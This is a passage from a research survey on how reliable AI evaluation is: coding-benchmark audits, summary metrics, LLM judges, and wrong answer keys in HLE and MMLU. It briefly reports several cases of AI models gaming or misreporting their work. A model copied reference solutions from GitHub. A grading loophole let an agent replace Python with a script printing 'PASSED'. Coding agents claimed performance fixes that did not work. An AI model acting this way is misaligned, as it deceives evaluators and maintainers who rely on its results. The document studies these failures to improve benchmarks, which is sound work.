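The engineers formed their own view first but could then consult the automatic analysis, so their reviews were not fully independent. Their judgments overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers and agents differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, instructions that omitted requirements and instructions that misled the model.

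OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A model can pass a broken task through weak tests, a lucky guess or knowledge of the answer. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

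Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro V2, published in October 2026, is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Automated audits flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and correcting tasks. If a hidden test checked a behaviour, the instructions had to state that behaviour without revealing how the reference fix achieves it. The engineers didn't rewrite tests to match the instructions, and they usually removed a task when its tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve each corrected task from its text alone.

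One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions didn't specify what to do when an application's name was unreadable. Models reported its folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No system had solved the task in the original benchmark, but after the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
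|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests contradict the instructions | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Together, these changes affected 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. About half of the changes concern the grading setup, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. The first four rows, which cover the instructions and tests, contain 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's 30%, though the two audits' categories don't match exactly.

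Dan and colleagues also closed several loopholes. The original setup graded each patch in the environment where the agent had just been working, so an agent could get full marks without editing any source file by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version grades each patch in a clean copy of the environment.

On the remaining 642 tasks, 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. The best, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, failed four tasks. A harder subset of 51 tasks separates the weaker systems better, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

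Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. The history of these two benchmarks supports the proposal, because developers used both to compare models for months before anyone published how many tasks were broken.

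### Correct patches that fail

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect overly strict tests automatically. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instructions and tests without seeing the reference fix. They assess whether the tests would accept every fix that a competent developer could reasonably write from the instructions. They score each task from 1, when the tests check what the instructions describe, to 4, when the tests check how the reference fix was written. A task counts as overspecified only if both judges give it at least 3.

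In one reported issue, a form for choosing dates crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text `0-0-0`, which does not appear in the issue. A fix that instead returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

On 206 tasks set aside for validation, the judges flagged 89% of those that human audits had found too strict and 4% of those that were clearly fine. They then flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no clearly fine Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

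The flags also confirm that OpenAI's 59.4% can't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

A patch that a strict test rejects may still be wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference fix. Of the regraded patches, 61% passed.

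Any loosened test will accept more patches, including wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed before now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches are surely wrong, so the real gain is smaller. The same model was also one of the judges and edited the tests, so the confirmation is less independent than it looks.

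### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error by strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added tests to catch those that the extra tests missed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

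In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail if the password were a number.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. The method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

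*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits individual patches instead of strengthening the tests in advance. An agent lists what the instructions require, looks for a requirement that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The reference fix must pass this test and the patch must fail it. A second agent, judging only by the instructions, must also agree that the test is fair.

For example, one test in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks and tests were written from scratch, checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch cut the end off the file, which corrupted it but also made it smaller, so the patch passed.

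The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts and rejected 34.4% of them. This figure varies widely between benchmarks, but it is a share of the passing patches, whereas the false-accept rate is a share of the wrong ones. The last column below estimates that rate from the paper's counts by treating every failed attempt as wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but wrong | Share of passes that were wrong | Estimated false-accept rate |
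|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

By this estimate, roughly a quarter of wrong patches pass the tests on each of the five benchmarks. The share of wrong passes differs mainly because wrong patches make up more of the attempts on some benchmarks. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are probably too low, since some of the failed patches there were correct. The figures for SkillsBench are based on only 13 tasks, and those for SWE-Marathon on only two.

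On SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of passing patches, while Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6%. Yu and colleagues tested patches from 30 systems submitted by the end of 2025, whereas Yao and colleagues tested two attempts per task by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Their standards also differ, because Yao and colleagues reject a patch only if it breaks a requirement they can trace to the instructions. Without a set of patches judged by both methods and by people, it is hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

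A score of 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows that nearly all of the system's patches pass the tests, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct. Yao and colleagues made two attempts at each task in the original benchmark, so their 219 wrong passes must come from at least 110 tasks. The repair removed 89 tasks and strengthened the tests of one. If the audit's verdicts are right, at least 20 tasks in the repaired version still have tests that accepted a wrong patch. Clearer instructions may stop models from repeating those mistakes, but the tests would not catch the mistakes if models did repeat them. Models may also remember the public fixes from training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

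### Why stronger tests can reject correct patches

The reference fix is the obvious source for a new test's expected result, but it contains choices that nobody asked for. Suppose the reference version of the bill-splitting function rounds to the nearest cent. If a developer adds a test that `split_bill(100, 3)` returns 33.33, a version that returns 33.333… will fail, even if the instructions never mention rounding.

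Yao and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of behaviours. Let T be what the tests check, P what the instructions require and G everything the reference fix does. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

Weak tests leave part of P unchecked. A new test based on the reference fix may check some of that part, but it may also check something in G that lies outside P, and then it can reject a correct patch. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that many tasks are not well formed, because their original tests already check details outside P.

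Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 test suites required details specific to the reference fix. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the figure is a share of test suites and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests would have rejected. They corrected the 53 suites before calculating their main results.

Their password example is debatable too. They summarise the issue as a request to change how Django passes the password, with no mention of passwords that are numbers. A maintainer might reasonably want the conversion, but a developer could also assume that passwords are text.

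Reusing a test on other patches carries a similar risk. Yao and colleagues also tried a version of their method that takes less work, running each new test on every patch for the same task. On three benchmarks, it rejected 64% of the patches that had passed, but their full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions, which leave it unclear whether a patch had to do what the test checks for. When they ran Yu and colleagues' strengthening method on the same benchmarks, the full audit again confirmed about half of the rejections.

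Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 sources in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' patches, and some of these changed a different part of the code. They recommend further inspecting patches that differ from the reference, and using a separate label for cases that remain uncertain.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 systems by an average of 14.6 points, while loosening the strict tests raised them by a median of at most 9 points. Stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 systems and looser tests changed the rank of 28, so a small gap in scores is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

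### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. They accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard slightly more lenient than usual.

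The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of their rejections therefore reflected taste or chance, so the researchers divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected score would be 50%. On average, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 35 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. The researchers concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

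The corrected scores for the models may be too low. The human-written patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer could have recognised some of them and been more willing to accept them, which would make the 68% baseline too high.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch didn't properly solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

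The first two are correctness failures that the tests missed, and only the third is about acceptability alone. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

The gap also depends on how many correct patches the tests reject, because the researchers assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. They checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result is much more reassuring than those of Aggarwal and Hu, but the sample was small and not random. If the tests reject correct patches more often than this, the real gap is smaller.

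The researchers stress that they did not find a limit to what the models could do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. A model that received the maintainers' comments might have fixed many of the problems, especially those of style. The experiment shows that code can pass the tests without being ready to merge, but not how much more work it would need.

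The models are also old. The earliest dates from mid-2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Over that period, test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the evidence for this trend was weak and depended on which models the researchers included. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

The most similar later test is FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote what they would require before merging a patch, spending over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, with 13.4%. This score is not comparable to the earlier results because the tasks are deliberately difficult and the maintainers wrote criteria in advance instead of reviewing each patch. Newer models have since appeared.

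*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests written by AI agents and compared them with human-written ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70% of those fixes. Almost nothing visible at the time of merging predicted which changes would need a fix.

Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents claimed to fix performance problems. Only 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence that the fix worked.

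## How well do automatic scores for summaries match human judgement?

A developer can run a program against tests, but no test can pass or fail a summary in the same way. One long meeting can have many good summaries with hardly a sentence in common. Readers also want a summary to say only what the source supports (faithfulness), include what matters (completeness) and leave out the rest (conciseness). These goals conflict, because adding detail makes a summary more complete but also longer and more likely to contain mistakes.

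### What word overlap measured

ROUGE scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written reference. *Text Summarization Techniques* (2017) gives its basic form, which counts runs of n words:

ROUGE-n = runs shared by the summary and the reference / runs in the reference

Suppose the reference summary is "the council approved the budget". A score that counts matching single words gives 4/5 to "the council rejected the budget", which is false, and 1/5 to "Councillors passed the spending plan", which is correct.

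*Neural Text Summarization* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 13 systems and found only weak correlations. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores were close, as they usually are in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near zero. According to *LLM-ReSum* (2026), people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older systems, even though GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower.

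### Scoring one fact at a time

Newer methods replace shared words with shared facts. *FineSurE* (2024) defines completeness and conciseness in terms of "key facts", the facts that a good summary should contain. The scoring takes four steps, usually with a judge model doing most of the work:

1. Split the summary into single claims. "Ana presented the budget and the council delayed the vote" contains two.
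2. Check each claim against the source.
3. List the key facts in the source.
4. Check which key facts the summary covers, and which of its claims match a key fact.

This gives three scores:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

completeness = key facts covered / all key facts

conciseness = claims that match a key fact / all claims

Take a meeting with ten key facts. A draft summary makes eight claims, and the transcript supports six of them. The other two report a decision that the council only discussed and a cost that nobody mentioned. Five of the supported claims each cover one key fact. The table compares this draft with a single correct sentence and with a full transcript of 200 claims:

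| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| One correct key fact | 1/1 = 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Full transcript | 200/200 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/200 = 0.05 |

The last two summaries are useless, yet each gets full marks on two of the three scores, so no single score is enough.

The scores reflect human judgment mainly through the list of key facts. For *UniSumEval* (2024), several language models proposed key facts, and people then checked that each one was important, correct and relevant. The formulas give every fact the same weight, so a wrong date for the next meeting lowers the score as much as an invented decision.

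### A fact-level judge and two annotators

Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, tested such a judge on summaries of five kinds of meeting, from design projects to parliamentary debates. They took the key facts from human-written minutes. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, split the texts into claims and labelled them. Two annotators then labelled 741 of the same items without seeing the judge's answers.

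The annotators followed strict rules. A summary that mentions a budget increase without giving its size doesn't count as covering the fact that the increase was 12%. If someone in the meeting said "around 25 euros", the claim "exactly 25 euros" counts as unsupported.

Sood and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of items that the judge had accepted and rejected, because raw agreement looks too high when most items get the same verdict. In a random sample, the judge would have accepted about 79% of claims as faithful.

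| | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the annotators | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Kappa between the judge and each annotator | 0.76 and 0.71 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 0.62 and 0.57 |
| Judge accepted, both annotators rejected | 18 | 34 | 32 |
| Judge rejected, both annotators accepted | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The judge did about as well as people on completeness but clearly worse on faithfulness and conciseness. It did worse on faithfulness possibly because checking it means searching a long transcript, while checking completeness only means searching a short summary. But this can't explain the result for conciseness, which the judge checked against the human minutes.

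Nearly all the judge's clear errors were false accepts, and they matter more than you would expect from the kappas. The judge had accepted at most 125 of the sampled claims as faithful, and both annotators rejected 32 of those, or at least a quarter. If the same share of all accepted claims is wrong, the tested system's faithfulness should be about 0.55 instead of the reported 0.74.

Sood and colleagues treat the scores as upper bounds but argue that comparisons between systems still hold, since the same judge scored them all. That assumes the judge is equally lenient with every system, and they checked this for only one. Even if it is, the scores understate the differences between systems. By my estimate from their counts, the judge passes roughly 40% of unsupported claims, which would shrink a real difference in faithfulness by about the same proportion. The annotators also worked from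 the judge's list of claims, so the study doesn't show whether the judge splits summaries into claims correctly.

### Human labels that miss errors

The comparison above assumes that the annotators are right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) questions this for benchmarks where people labelled each summary as a whole as faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators label a summary faithful if most of it is right.

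To test this, the researchers had five judge models label every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful) and combined the labels in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, and the mean gives partial credit. A summary with two good sentences and one bad one gets a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators applied the strict rule and the judges made no mistakes, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly. But if a judge wrongly labels just one sentence as unfaithful, the minimum drops to 0, while the mean falls much less. The researchers therefore calculated how accurate a judge had to be for the comparison to work. They checked the judges against a sample of 492 sentences they had labelled themselves, and all five were accurate enough.

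On two of the four benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the mean correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five judges. With the largest judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean correlated better for three of the five judges.

The two clearest results, however, are weak evidence about annotators. HaluEval's creators counted the news articles' existing summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful ones, so the labels don't come from people rating summaries. On AggreFact-Other, the mean and the minimum give different answers only for summaries that mix good and bad sentences. The researchers classed 4% of the sampled summaries as mixed, while the judges classed 47% that way. Much of the difference between the two rules may therefore come from the judges'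 mistakes.

The manual checks are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that were labelled "faithful" but contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN and 7% on DiverSumm. A reviewer confirmed 10 of 13 flagged sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 on DiverSumm. Both percentages are low, but the method can't find errors that any of the judges missed.

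Human labels also appear to miss errors in individual sentences. In two datasets with human labels for each sentence, all five judges found an unsupported claim in 14% and 10% of the sentences marked faithful. The reviewer confirmed 4 of 10 cases in one dataset and 5 of 10 in the other, which suggests that about 5% of the "faithful" sentences contain a real error. One sentence gave the number of a council resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another said a city would provide land for housing, when the source mentioned only a recommendation to approve this.

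When an evaluator catches such an error, its agreement with the human labels falls even though it is right. This can happen even when two people agree on the label. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians and a language model judged whether a hospital summary reflected particular sentences from the patient's notes. In 58 cases, the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model. A third reviewer, working blind, sided with the model in 26 of them. Researchers should therefore read a sample of the disagreements before blaming an evaluator for low agreement.

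### Tuning a judge on a few hundred labels

Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until its scores match a set of human labels. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, did this for a related task, in which models turn structured data into sentences. As with summaries, the text must be faithful to its source. The researchers rated 540 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and tuned the prompt on them with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They then gave the finished prompt to DeepSeek and three other models, and also tested them on 108 outputs that had played no part in the tuning. Agreement is a kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

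| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the prompt came to fit quirks of the tuning items that new items don't share. This is plausible, because they had revised the prompt in response to DeepSeek's answers. The other judges' stability is less impressive for the same reason, since nobody had tuned the prompt to them. With 108 items, the size of DeepSeek's drop is uncertain. Its share of exact matches fell only from 55% to 48%, which could be chance.

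The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The researchers tested whether models are less faithful to data that contradict what they have learned. With Kimi as the judge, false data lowered faithfulness by a negligible 0.05 points compared with true data. With DeepSeek, the drop was 0.18 points, which the researchers could easily have reported as a real weakness of the models that wrote the text.

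### What clinical summaries leave out

In medicine, a missing fact can do more harm than an awkward sentence. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ten physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and made-up or incorrect information five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe". The tool used the original GPT-4 from 2023 and could read only a few notes at a time, so newer tools may omit less. The physicians commented only on what they noticed, so the true number of omissions may be higher.

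Judge models have the same difficulty with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. The researchers tested eight versions of a judge that reads the transcript and the note. The judges scored the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

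In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Two versions of the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict and had instructions to look for missing information. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues argue that the judge can look up an invented finding in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check. Their remedy is steps 3 and 4 of the fact-level method, in which the judge lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate calls caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt that followed the same steps caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. This is an improvement, but even the better method misses almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods fail when a fact missing from one section of the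 note appears in another.

The remedy may not explain all of the improvement, because the eight judges had to answer without reasoning first, while the successful prompt allowed reasoning. Without reasoning, that same prompt ranked only 55% of the omission pairs correctly. Fox works for Composo, an evaluation company, and one of the other judges in the study was Composo's product.

Fox and colleagues couldn't use existing clinician-written notes as an answer key. They checked 98 such notes from two public datasets against the transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy. The two datasets averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. Many were missing facts, some of which a clinician may have had good reason to leave out.

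Deciding which facts matter is difficult. Two language models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly (kappa 0.18). Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's own summary would reflect, instead of asking a language model to grade importance. For each new AI summary, a judge model checks whether it covers the 100 sentences with the highest predictions, and the method lists those that are missing.

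Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions as important omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the figures were 83 and 17. Past summaries therefore seem to predict what clinicians want better than a language model's selections do. The clinicians disagreed on 70 of the 250 suggestions, and the study doesn't show how many important omissions the method failed to list.

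### Scores for whole clinical summaries

Many hospitals and benchmark developers have a language model rate the whole text instead of checking individual facts. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports the most favourable result, using a validated rating form for clinical summaries. OpenAI's o3-mini had an agreement coefficient of 0.818 with expert raters, about the same as the experts had with one another. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with 600 seconds for a person.

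High pooled agreement between judge models and human experts can hide frequent differences in individual scores. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six judge models with clinical experts on four sets of German hospital documents. For summaries of medical reports, pooled agreement with the experts was as high as 0.87. Yet one of the best-aligned judges gave a different score from the expert panel in 57.2% of ratings across two sets of summaries.

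Many of those differences were a single point on a five-point scale, and individual experts also differed from their panel. The direction of the differences is more worrying, because random disagreement would be too high as often as too low. On the report summaries, the judge almost always overrated conciseness, overrated accuracy far more often than it underrated it, and tended to underrate thoroughness. A hospital that relied on these scores could think its summaries were more accurate than its clinicians would rate them.

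The judges also preferred machine-written text more often than the experts did. The experts preferred discharge summaries written by people in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge preferred them in 66.3%. Results outside medicine are mixed. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges favoured machine-written summaries, most strongly when these shared few words with the human version. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges and people both rated human-written summaries higher. The machine-written summaries matched the human ones on coherence and conciseness but not on informativeness or faithfulness.

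In letters to cancer patients, the most sensitive automatic judge caught 90% of the serious errors that experts had marked, but it also raised many false alarms. The least sensitive judge caught 13%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such a judge could select texts for clinicians to review but should not approve texts by itself.

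## How well do automatic scores for reasoning catch wrong steps and wrong answers?

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a program can score a solution by comparing its last line with an answer key. This method misses wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer, and the key can be wrong. Judge models can check each step, but they miss some mistakes. Formal proof checkers are far more reliable, but a person still has to confirm that the proved statement is the intended one.

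### How a program matches answers

The model is usually instructed to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. A program extracts the answer, removes formatting such as spaces and currency signs, and compares it with the answer key. The program may require identical text, allow a small numerical difference, or test whether two formulas are algebraically equal. For free-form answers, a judge model often does the comparison instead.

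A looser comparison causes fewer false rejects but more false accepts. For example, if three people split a bill of 100 and the question asks for each share to the nearest cent, the correct answer is 33.33. An exact text match rejects "33.33 each". Extracting the number and allowing a difference of 0.01 accepts this answer, but also accepts 33.34. A solution that reaches the length limit before stating an answer scores zero under all of these rules, however good its reasoning.

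### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

None of this helps if the answer key is wrong. The best-documented case of a wrong key is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions on more than 100 subjects and competed for $500,000 in prizes. About 80% of the questions need an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

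The makers kept only questions that leading models failed. Scale AI reports that this cut about 70,000 trial questions to 13,000, and expert reviewers then cut those to 3,000. The filter made the questions harder, but it also raised the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If 4% of the 70,000 questions had wrong keys and no model's answer matched those keys, all 2,800 would pass the filter and make up 22% of the 13,000.

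The reviewers who could have caught these errors spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own search agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one read the question. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, and which chemists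 doubt would be a gas or chemically inert.

The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. They also removed some questions and replaced some of those with others from a reserve pool.

The most thorough review comes from the technology company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged whether each question was clear and its answer correct. Several models also tried the question eight times, to see whether they could reproduce the answer. Alibaba's own experts then made the decision, and passed 668 questions without changes.
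2. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections. Models suggested others, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

The remaining 689 questions are labelled uncertain, which doesn't mean they are wrong. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in subjects where experts can settle the answer reliably, such as mathematics and physics, and treated other subjects cautiously.

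Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some revisions concern the wording of the question or the published explanation. Models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had an error in the original question or answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions with such errors. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up between 18% and 33% of all the questions. This is consistent with the two earlier checks, which covered fewer questions.

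Some of the gain may come from how the keys were corrected. Experts checked keys more closely when the models disputed them, so the corrected keys will tend to agree with the models, even where the models were wrong. The experts had the final say, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Models are still useful for finding wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study of MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies and investigated 69 where the models' answers cast doubt on the key. The key was wrong in 63 of them, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Comparing models' answers with the key is an easy way to choose questions for people to check, but it can't find a wrong key when the models give the same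 wrong answer.

### What the errors do to a score

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and a the model's accuracy on the sound ones. If the model never matches a wrong key, then

score = (1 − e) × a

If the answer key is wrong for 18% of questions, a model that gets 90% of the other questions right scores 74%, and a perfect model scores 82%. A higher score would suggest that the model had memorised wrong keys. Wrong keys matter little when models score 10%, because nearly all the lost points come from the models' own mistakes. Once models score 70% or more, wrong keys can account for over half of the lost points.

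Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, adopted it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 68%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58% and GPT-6 Astra only 50%.

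The lower knowledge scores may only mean that models don't know enough obscure facts. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, since FutureHouse found many of them in questions about published science. The announcement gives no error rate for the refined keys, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing 32% comes from Claude's mistakes. The scoring adds a little more uncertainty because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets one attempt at each question and a judge model decides whether its answer matches the key. The questions are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

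### Right answers with wrong steps

Even a perfect key says nothing about the reasoning. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, took 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and had a judge model check every step. They report these counts:

| Final answer | Every step right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 194 | 194 |
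| Wrong | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. Across all solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of steps were wrong, and training on the final answer alone would have rewarded every one of those wrong steps. RubricBench includes similar cases, where a correct conclusion hides an error. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

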